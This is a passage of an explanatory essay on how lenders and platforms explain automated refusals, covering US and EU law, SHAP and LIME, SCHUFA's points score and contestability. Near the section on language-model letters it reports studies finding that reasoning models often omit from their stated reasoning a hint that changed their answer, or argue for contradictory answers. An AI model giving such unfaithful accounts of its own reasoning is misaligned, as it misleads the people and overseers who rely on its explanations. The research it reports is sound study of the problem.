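American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and many work from a printed list. Regulation B includes sample forms that list the most common reasons, with a space for others. The list suits a lender that looks at income, debts and payment history, but it is much less suitable for a machine-learning model that also uses data such as where the applicant shops.

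The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed this in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concerned lenders whose models are too complex for the lenders to identify why an applicant was rejected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* that these lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. In practice, they must either find a way to extract the reasons or use a different model.

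Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the nearest item on a checklist of reasons if the real reason is missing. It must change the form or write the reason in the open field, even if the reason will surprise the applicant. Vague reasons are also inadequate. If a model rejects someone because of her profession, the Bureau thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender regarded the profession as a sign of future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops should probably name the type of shop and not just cite her "purchasing history".

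Neither circular is in effect today, because the Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in a notice that the trade association America's Credit Unions quotes in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it decided not to enforce the guidance or rely on it in the meantime.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never created duties of their own. The Bureau had written in the 2023 circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on lenders. That circular's central point came from the official commentary to Regulation B, which is not on the list of withdrawn guidance. Under the commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".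 A lender that knowingly ticks the wrong box is therefore still in breach in December 2026, as it was in 2024.

The Bureau has withdrawn its position on the harder examples. The commentary does not settle whether "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for an applicant whose profession counted against her, so a lender can now argue that it is without contradicting the regulator's current guidance. The law is clearer on opaque models, because the statute requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complexity. But some lenders will notice that the federal agency mainly responsible for enforcing the rule no longer endorses its own explanation of it.

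States can still act. In July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, the Massachusetts Attorney General settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and the allegations, which Earnest denies. The allegations include a detailed account of how stock reasons can go wrong.

When Earnest's employees rejected an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu omitted some of the educational variables that Earnest's models used, such as school rank and degree type. An employee who could not find the real reason chose another. Earnest later introduced a model that generated the reasons automatically, but this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. The file then went to an employee, who had no insight into the scoring model but had to work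 out why it had declined the application.

One of the educational variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest's use of this rate made the company more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. If the rate was missing from the menu while the model still used it, rejected applicants could not have learned from their notices that their college had counted against them. It is unclear how often this happened, because Earnest stopped using the variable in its refinancing model in September 2017 and the settlement does not give dates for the versions of the menu.

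The Attorney General alleges that Earnest knew or should have known what was happening, but it could have happened without anyone at the company having a bad motive. An employee with a queue of files and a fixed menu of reasons will pick a reason even if none fits, and the resulting notice contains reasons and looks complete.

Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle all the allegations, most of which did not concern notices. It also agreed to use interpretable models for credit decisions and to make it possible to validate every reason on every notice. Checking only that each notice contains a reason would not meet that commitment. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presents the case as a warning to other lenders in *AG Campbell announces $2.5 million settlement with student loan lender*. However, Earnest settled without an admission, so the settlement does not prove the allegations,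 and it does not bind other lenders.

### Empty letters that may be lawful

The German consumer federation vzbv asked the public in late 2024 to report credit refusals and received 61 reports by February 2025. In 46 of them, the consumer said they got no information about the reasons. The federation's *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025) also quotes letters in which lenders appeared to give an explanation.

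One bank wrote that it checks creditworthiness under internal rules, that it considers many criteria, and that the overall result can be negative without any single criterion being decisive. This could be true of Marta. She was 40 points short of the threshold and her largest deduction, for card balances, was 38, so no single item explains the refusal. Yet the bank could easily have named the three items that lowered her score, and a letter that mentions only "many criteria" would have fitted any other rejected applicant equally well.

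Another lender told a customer that there could be several reasons why it had refused payment by instalments. It advised him not to miss payments and, if his basket was too expensive, to remove some items and try again. But it never told him whether his basket had been too expensive, so he could have removed items without changing the result. vzbv objects that such letters prompt people into pointless effort. A third bank wrote that the relevant information was a trade secret.

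No court or regulator has ruled on these letters, and whether they were lawful depends on facts not given in them. If software alone made the decision and the customer had asked for an explanation, most of the letters would fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard, and the one making a blanket claim of secrecy certainly would. If an employee genuinely made the decision, the GDPR gave the customer no right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive's broader right did not apply until November 2026. Some of these uninformative letters may therefore have been lawful.

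The directive entitles people to an explanation only if they request one, so a bank can still send everyone the same vague letter and give real explanations only to the few who write back.

Asking for a human review may not help either, as one applicant's story shows. Software rejected his credit card application, although he reported a regular income and no debts. The rejection letter mentioned his right to a personal review, so he requested one. The bank reviewed the application, rejected it again without reasons and referred him to a branch. The branch also refused, and referred him for further information to a branch that had already turned him down. On his account, the bank provided the human intervention that Article 22 requires but at no stage gave him reasons he could contest.

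### Missing notices in New York

Fines cannot be used to estimate how common empty compliance is. According to Rijo, the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. In 2026, the authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention, and people who do not know of a right will not complain that a company ignored it. Researchers can therefore estimate how common empty compliance is only by examining organisations whether or not anyone has complained.

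Researchers have done this for New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which governs automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences between sexes, races and ethnic groups, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The employer does not have to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected. The law therefore imposes only a limited duty to explain, and how employers responded to it is evidence more about disclosure than about reasons.

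For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators recorded what 391 employers had posted. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The 97% figure cannot be read as the share of employers that broke the law. Some may have used a covered tool and ignored their obligations, while others may have read the law narrowly, since it leaves employers to decide whether their system is in scope. An employer might reason, for instance, that its software does not really do the screening because recruiters look at the software's ranking before they choose. Some employers had no covered tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid such tools, even though the city was not enforcing it.

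All of these look the same on an employer's website. The number of employers that failed to post a required notice could be anywhere from zero, if only the 13 that posted one used a covered tool, to 378, if all 391 did. The investigators' data cannot narrow that range. The study's title refers to this problem, since a missing document is a null result rather than a proven breach. The narrow readings are probably the most interesting possibility, because they would be creative compliance of the kind McBarnet and Whelan described, but the data don't show how common they were.

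Gerchick and colleagues (2025) instead collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit, a figure with the same ambiguity as the students' count. Posted documents did not necessarily help applicants. Consumer Reports, which was involved in the New York research, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers cannot be expected to find the notices and audits or use them.

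It is easier to judge a published audit than to tell whether a missing one was required. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 over the law's first two years. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies with published audits and found one compliance problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

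This is the best evidence from New York of form without substance, because all 32 companies had published audits. The city's reviewers passed nearly all of them, but the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. These findings do not give a failure rate, because the violations are only potential, several could belong to one company, and companies that publish audits are unlikely to be typical. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though they also report the department's side.

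The city's low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's information line, most of their complaints never reached the department. In one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department also struggled to detect breaches where employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

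### Statements of reasons from online platforms

Social media platforms do produce explanations, and researchers can study them in enormous numbers. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Where relevant, the statement must cover the use of automated means. Platforms also send their statements to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

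*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure and that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X (formerly Twitter).

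*Automated Transparency* (2024) combined legal analysis with a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that compliance "remains problematic", because the structure of the database leaves platforms a great deal of discretion. Platforms fill in set fields and pick from set categories, so they can complete the form with a category too broad to show which rule the user broke. Earnest's employees allegedly had the same problem with their drop-down menu, but in the database's case the regulator designed the categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) proposes using large language models to match these categories to the relevant parts of each platform's terms and conditions, which would be less necessary if platforms routinely gave that detail themselves.

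The entries, however numerous, show what platforms report to the Commission, and the message to the user may contain more or less detail. The database also leaves out the moderated content, so a researcher can see how often a platform gave "scope of service" as its ground but cannot check whether that ground was correct. The studies therefore support a fairly strong claim that reporting is vague and inconsistent, but only a weak one about the explanations given to individual users.

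### Asking companies to explain themselves

The most direct test is to send many companies the same request and compare the answers. Dexe, Ledendal and Franke did so in *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020). Consumers cited the GDPR right to meaningful information and asked seven Swedish home insurers, which together held 90–95% of the market, how they set premiums. Some replies listed factors, some gave examples and some described the logic. At least three probably came too late to satisfy the regulation.

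In *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Dexe and a larger group of colleagues extended the method to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, using requests from volunteers. They again found shortcomings and omissions in the answers.

This design avoids the main weakness of the enforcement cases, since nobody needs to suspect anything before asking. It also produces a letter to read, which the New York students often lacked. But the samples are small and come from one industry, and the customers were asking about a price rather than a refusal. An insurer might also have doubted that setting a premium has "similarly significant" effects under Article 22, and so could have regarded even a thin answer as more than it owed. Both studies predate *Dun & Bradstreet*, so they cannot show whether answers have improved since the Court clarified the standard.

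The closest estimate of a rate for refusals comes from a telephone survey in vzbv's study. The polling company forsa interviewed 7,197 adults in Germany in November and December 2024. Lenders had refused 101 of them a loan or a purchase by instalments in the previous two years. Of these, 40% said they received no reason, and another 24% said they received one they could not follow.

For the 40% who were given no reason, the lender did not comply even in form, if it owed them reasons at all. The 24% who were given a reason but did not understand it are closer to examples of compliance in form only. With only 101 people in the sample, the true figure for this second group could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. The interviewers did not establish how many of the refusals were automated, and some people may have failed to understand a good explanation. Others may have been given a false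 explanation that they could follow, and the survey would have counted them as having understood.

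## Is the explanation true of the system that made the decision?

A false explanation can be as easy to follow as a true one, so a refused applicant cannot tell whether hers is true by reading it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Both the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and the official commentary to Regulation B require some form of faithfulness.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) breaks faithfulness into parts. An explanation has no false positives if every input it names influenced the result, and no false negatives if every input it leaves out was irrelevant. The letter citing Marta's card balances and address has no false positives, since both lowered her score. Her age is a false negative, because it lowered her score by 22 points and the letter omits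 it. An explanation that accurately reveals discrimination is faithful under this definition, so faithfulness doesn't measure whether a decision was fair.

Explanations made after a decision can misdescribe how the system reached it, because of the way organisations produce them. When a bank scores applications with a complex model, each score comes from thousands of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could read. To find reasons, the bank can run a second program that feeds altered applications into the model and infers the reasons from how the score changes. The reasons it gives depend on which alterations it tries and how it summarises the results.

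### How SHAP and LIME reach their numbers

SHAP divides a gap in the score among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added, and the order matters when inputs interact. Suppose a system gives 600 points to an applicant with low card balances and a settled address. High balances alone lower the score to 590, and a recent move alone leaves it at 600, but an applicant with both gets 540. If SHAP introduces the balances first, they account for 10 of the 60 lost points and the move for the other 50. If it introduces the move first, the move accounts for none of the loss and the balances for all 60 points. Averaging the two orders attributes 35 of the lost points to the balances and 25 to the move.

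Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for an input j:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

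The results always add up to the gap, but they do not necessarily describe what the system did. The system in the example penalises a combination of factors, so an applicant who reads that her move lowered her score by 25 points may think she would have scored 565 without it, when she would have scored 590.

A further difficulty is that a scoring system cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill them in with other people's data. The version that Popoola and Sheppard give uses values typical of people who share the known inputs. It can therefore attribute part of a low score to an input that the system ignores. If people in Marta's district tend to earn less, learning her district lowers her expected score, even if the system never uses the district. Another version fills the gaps without regard to the known inputs. This gives an unused input a contribution of zero, but it makes the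 system score nearly impossible combinations of inputs, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account.

The number of groups S also doubles with each additional input. Twelve inputs produce 4,096 groups and thirty produce more than a billion, so programs often estimate the figures from a sample of the groups. Sovrano and colleagues note that such approximations can make SHAP less faithful.

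LIME fits its simple formula to random variations on the applicant's data and gives the most weight to those closest to her actual data. Someone has to decide how much the variations may differ from it, and this choice can completely change the explanation.

Suppose the system deducts 30 points from anyone who owes more than €5,000 on credit cards. According to the bank's data, Marta owes €6,400. If LIME varies her balance by at most €500, every variation loses the 30 points, so LIME gives card balances no weight. If it varies her balance by up to €3,000, some variations fall below the limit and score higher, so card balances appear as a reason. SHAP would also count them if most of the applicants in its comparison group owe less than €5,000. So a bank that used SHAP and a bank that used LIME with the narrow setting could give Marta different main reasons for the same refusal. The narrow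 result is true of small changes, since owing €300 less would not have helped her, but it poorly explains why the bank refused.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that after-the-fact methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a system reasons fairly. They argue that one cannot determine how a system treats protected groups from its results without also making assumptions about cause and effect. Their conclusion concerns certifying fairness, so a SHAP figure may still be accurate in a particular case. It does mean, however, that the figure is an estimate whose error may be larger for some groups than for others. They also cite research showing that people can deliberately manipulate SHAP and LIME explanations to conceal discrimination.

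### Two main reasons for one refusal

Even a fully visible formula that requires no estimation can yield two different main reasons for a decision. A hypothetical lender scores applicants as 2 × income points + 3 × history points. An applicant with 3 income points and 4 history points scores 18, and the lender refuses her. To say which factor mattered most, the lender has to compare her with someone, and the answer can depend on whom it chooses.

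| Comparison group | Average points (income, history) | Average score | Income shortfall | History shortfall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 5 and 5 | 25 | 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 | 3 × (5 − 4) = 3 | Income |
| All applicants | 6 and 7 | 33 | 2 × (6 − 3) = 6 | 3 × (7 − 4) = 9 | History |

In each row, the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference between her score and the group's average. The version of SHAP that ignores the known inputs when it fills in the missing ones would produce the same figures.

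An American lender may use either row. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary, describes two acceptable methods. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or it can use the average of all applicants. It can also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either. The averages may come from when the lender developed the system or from its later use, so a lender using ten-year-old averages and one using last month's could also give different reasons.

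The choice of comparison group matters most for heavily weighted factors on which the two groups differ. In the example, switching groups adds 2 points to the income shortfall and 6 to the history shortfall, which reverses their order. The applicant would lose little in this case, because the lender would probably list both factors. But when there are twenty factors and the notice normally gives no more than four reasons, the choice of group can determine whether she is told about a factor at all.

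The commentary does require the reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored, which rules out the SHAP result that attributes the decision to an unused district. It also requires a lender to disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is obscure. But this second requirement does little to restrict the choice of group, because the method determines which reasons are principal.

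The rules are stricter about which part of the process the reasons describe. If the applicant fails the automated score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer considered. If her score is borderline and the officer decides against her, they must come from both. A lender that always took its reasons from the score would sometimes accurately explain a step that the applicant had passed.

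None of the European duties specifies a comparison group, so Marta's bank has even more freedom. She scored 70 points below the average applicant, and card balances accounted for the largest part of that gap. She was only 40 points below the applicants who barely reached 580. If many of them also carry high card balances, that gap might break down as 20 points for age, 13 for her address and 12 for card balances, less 5 for a good income. Her age would then be the main reason. Both breakdowns are true of the same system, and the bank could choose the first without meaning to hide the second. The safest course is to state the comparison group alongside the reasons, since "lower than the average applicant" and "lower than applicants we barely accepted" are different claims.

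### How the methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank explanation methods by how well they fit the AI Act. They selected ten methods that appeared in at least ten of thirty recent surveys. A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each article requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must avoid false positives and false negatives, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and name few factors. They treat resistance to manipulation as partly required and completeness as not required.

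They then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, rescaled the ratings and averaged them within three categories. Each method's total is the average of its three category scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (a short if-then rule) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with SHAP's help) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
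| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The published ranking lists only the top three totals, so the totals for DiCE and LIME come from applying the study's formula to its ratings. LIME got the lowest possible rating for stability because its random variations can produce a different explanation on each run. DiCE, Anchors and one other method got the same rating for similar reasons. This is a problem for a bank that has to give the same customer an explanation twice.

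These numbers are expert opinions. The researchers began with estimates from ChatGPT, changed all of them after reading the literature, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not run the methods on a credit model. The ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, and the study rescales them so that a method with the worst rating on everything would still get 0.20. So SHAP's 0.80 does not mean that a SHAP explanation is 80% compliant, and Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of compliance. The order of the methods did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that check, and the ratings are the least certain part.

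SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness applies only to exact values, which banks with many inputs often cannot calculate. Its good mark for stability applies to a fixed model and input, so it doesn't reflect what happens when the comparison group changes. The ranking is decent evidence that a bank choosing between the two common methods should prefer SHAP to LIME, but much weaker evidence that SHAP's account of any particular refusal is true.

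### Reasons written by language models

Sovrano and colleagues rated how methods extract information from a system, but not how someone then presents it to the reader. A bank can use a large language model to present that information in a letter. Whether the letter is faithful to the system depends mainly on what the bank gives the model.

It is safer for the bank to calculate Marta's SHAP figures and ask the language model only to put them into plain English. The model might still leave out her age, or add that people who have just moved are unreliable, which no figure supports. But an employee or another program can catch such errors by comparing each sentence with the figures. Any faults in the figures, including a poor choice of comparison group, will remain in the letter.

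In the other arrangement, the bank gives the model Marta's application and the refusal, and asks for the reasons. The model has no access to the scoring system, so it can only write what would usually justify a refusal. High card balances are a sensible guess, and in her case a correct one, but the guess would be just as sensible if the system had ignored her balances. Giving the model the same application with the opposite result can expose the problem. If it writes an equally convincing letter explaining why the bank approved the loan, the reasons came from the result and are not evidence of how the bank reached it.

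Even if such a letter is well written, specific to the applicant and correct about every fact in her file, it fails the European requirement to describe the procedure actually applied. It also fails the American requirement to describe the factors actually scored, unless it happens to match them.

A third possibility is that the language model made the decision itself and then explained it. Research suggests that its explanation may still leave out something that influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

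In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both and argues for each answer is evidently justifying a conclusion it reached some other way. They found this pattern in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

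Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable on one test and nearly flawless on the other, but the tests measure different things. The first measures whether a model's explanation mentions an influence that it might be expected to leave out, and the second measures whether the model's arguments contradict each other. The first is closer to Marta's situation, because her age is the kind of influence that a polite letter would omit. Both studies used general questions rather than loan applications, so neither gives a rate for credit refusals, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They do show that a fluent and detailed account can omit a decisive factor, so a bank needs some check other than reading the letter.

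### A model that states its own rule

The main remedy is to use a system simple enough that its decision rule can serve as the explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. In its settlement with Massachusetts, the American student lender Earnest committed to using interpretable models.

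A much larger example is SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which introduced a new score in March 2026. SCHUFA describes the score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a consumer guide, lists the range of points for each criterion. A clean payment record earns 264 points. Twenty years at the same address earn 94, while someone who has just moved gets none. Having no more than one credit inquiry from outside the banking sector in the past year earns 99 points, and having two earns 71. Someone with full marks except for a recent move and a second inquiry would therefore have 999 − 94 − 28 = 877 points.

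A reader can explain that result without SHAP, and can also test SCHUFA's general claims. SCHUFA puts the weight of inquiries in the new score at around 20%, down from 40% in its existing score for banks. In Jäger's list, the two criteria that count inquiries are worth up to 117 and 99 points, or 216 of 999 (about 22%). For its older industry scores, by contrast, SCHUFA describes the calculation by types of data, such as payment defaults and credit use.

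A points table still has the problem of the comparison group, which first arose with a simple formula. But the problem is harmless here because the reader can see every item and make any comparison she likes.

The larger weakness is that a person may get a perfect explanation of a score that was not used in the decision. Under the old system, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, the basic score SCHUFA showed consumers differed from the one it showed businesses. The new score is supposed to be the same for both. But according to Jäger, only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use it at first and half by the end of 2026, and banks will not apply it before 2028. A consumer adviser whom Jäger quotes asks which score applies in the meantime and how it is calculated.

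In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA maintains other models besides the new score, some of them more complex. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, mentions a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it is less transparent than it pretends to be, although companies can get additional credit data from it on request. Banks may also apply their own criteria, such as income, that are not among the twelve. A refused mortgage applicant may therefore add up her twelve items correctly and still know nothing about the figure that decided her case.

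Some people also find the published score hard to follow. Vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports complaints that the consumer federation collected from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts was angry to get 695 points. Others saw their rating fall when the system changed and received only general information when they asked why. These are selected cases, so they cannot show how common the problem is, and they mix two complaints. Someone who asks what her flat has to do with her finances understands the rule but wants it justified, which a points table doesn't do. Explaining why a rating fell requires both the old formula and the new one, and the old one was secret. Courts are still working out how much SCHUFA must explain to people who ask. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned judgments in four disputes about SCHUFA's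 explanations and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, so a lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and accept more who would not. By Hesse's count, SCHUFA cut its criteria from about 100 to twelve, and the ones it dropped very likely contained some useful information. A separate mortgage score remains, which suggests that some lenders still want more detail. Rudin replies that complex models often have little or no advantage on data with meaningful, well-organised inputs. Credit files mostly fit that description. The loss of accuracy has to be measured on each lender's data, and a lender that claims it is large should be able to show a comparison of the simple and complex models.

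Another objection is that people who know a published rule can raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. According to Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology blog, SCHUFA's official reason for keeping its earlier formula secret was to prevent manipulation. The points table limits how far people can do this. The payment record and the ages of the address, the oldest bank account and the oldest credit card make up 508 of the 999 points. People cannot quickly increase those ages, and paying bills on time to gain points does not harm the lender.

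Other responses are less welcome. Some of the people who complained to the consumer advice centres felt they had to avoid switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider to protect their score. If many people keep an old credit card only for the points it adds to their score, the age of a card will gradually predict less about who repays, and SCHUFA will have to revise the table. That is a real drawback of publishing the rule, but a person who cannot see the rule cannot notice when the agency applies it to her wrongly.

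## Does a true explanation let a person challenge the decision?

Marta's bank might truthfully tell her that it would have approved her loan if her card balances had been €1,500. That helps her see what to change to get a loan, but it may give her no grounds to contest the refusal.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person assumes about the decision. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right and she would not have repaid, so she has to change her situation. An applicant who contests the decision believes that she would have repaid and that the lender misjudged her.

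According to Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a lender loses little by advising a customer on her next application, but it may face a liability claim if it helps her find an error in its decision on the last one. They also conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes, because advice has to concern things a person can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot.

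### Advice about the next application

Recourse is the easier purpose for an explanation to serve, but even true advice on how to get a different decision can fail. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that such advice assumes a person can simply change one input while everything else stays the same. Their example is a change of job.

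Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income and two for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 49 points. An applicant who earns €36,000 and has been in her job for four years has 44. The lender tells her, correctly, that €5,000 more income would have been enough. She finds a job that pays €41,000 and applies again, but her years in the job have gone back to zero, so she has only 41 points. If she had stayed in her old job another year, a raise of €3,000 would have been enough.

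The advice also rests on other assumptions. A program that looks for the smallest change needs a common scale for euros of income and months of employment. If it bases that scale on how much each input varies among past applicants, the scale does not measure how hard a change would be for this applicant. The program also ignores how a change would affect the rest of her life. If she emptied a savings account to clear a card balance, for example, she might be unable to pay the deposit on a flat. It also assumes the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues accepted that counterfactuals guide future decisions best where the model changes little or the lender keeps an unchanged copy for that person.

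A lender could give better advice if it knew more about an applicant's circumstances, but learning more would intrude on her privacy. The lender also decides which changes to mention, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it may choose them in its own interest. Even if it chooses honestly, the applicant can receive good advice without learning what counted most heavily against her, because a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would lead to approval.

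### When a decision counts as wrong

A person who contests a decision has to show that it was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues define two senses in which a decision can be wrong. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y, meaning that the lender approves an applicant who would repay and rejects one who would not. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is just.

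Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender has to rely on an applicant's features x, such as income and debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let τ be the threshold the lender has chosen. A decision is epistemically correct if the lender approves when p(x) > τ and refuses otherwise.

Suppose 85 of every 100 people with Marta's finances would repay, and the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 90%. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect for the 85 who would repay.

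In practice the lender doesn't know p(x) either. It uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the data in its files, x̃, and approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. The model can be wrong and so can the data. This gives four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Evidence the lender overlooked |
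| Epistemic contestability | Her true features did not justify the refusal | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

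Measuring decisions by the lender's own standards is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it awkward to reject a complaint based on principles it has adopted.

### Why common explanations reveal only nearby errors

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately unconstrained model on German credit data. It refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved her had she asked for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval harder. If they are right, the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests, but the counterfactual doesn't reveal whether it should have approved the smaller loan or refused both.

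In a simplified version of their proof, a lender requires a probability of repayment above 50%, but its model wrongly approves people whose true probability is just over 25%. An applicant with a 20% probability of repaying learns that the model would have approved an almost identical person with a 26% probability. She rightly concludes that something has gone wrong, but the error is the other person's approval, and her own refusal was correct.

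LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for a larger loan made her more likely to repay. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this shows that the model's estimate is wrong for some applicant similar to her. But an estimate can be wrong without changing a decision. If the model puts an applicant's probability of repaying at 40% when it is really 30%, and the lender requires 50%, the lender would refuse the loan with either figure.

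Anchors explains a decision with a short if-then rule that nearly always produces the same result for similar people. Suppose the rule is that the model refuses anyone who has a low bank balance and wants to borrow for more than 31 months. An applicant might object that people with large savings should get long loans regardless. If she is right, the model wrongly refuses people who fit the rule but have large savings, though she may not have large savings herself.

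All three arguments assume that the intuition is sound, and some intuitions aren't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may indicate a higher risk because it can go with irregular self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues offer no theorem about SHAP. They dismiss a counterfactual version of it in a footnote, arguing that it relies too much on predictions for people unlike the applicant.

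### Evidence that could reverse a decision

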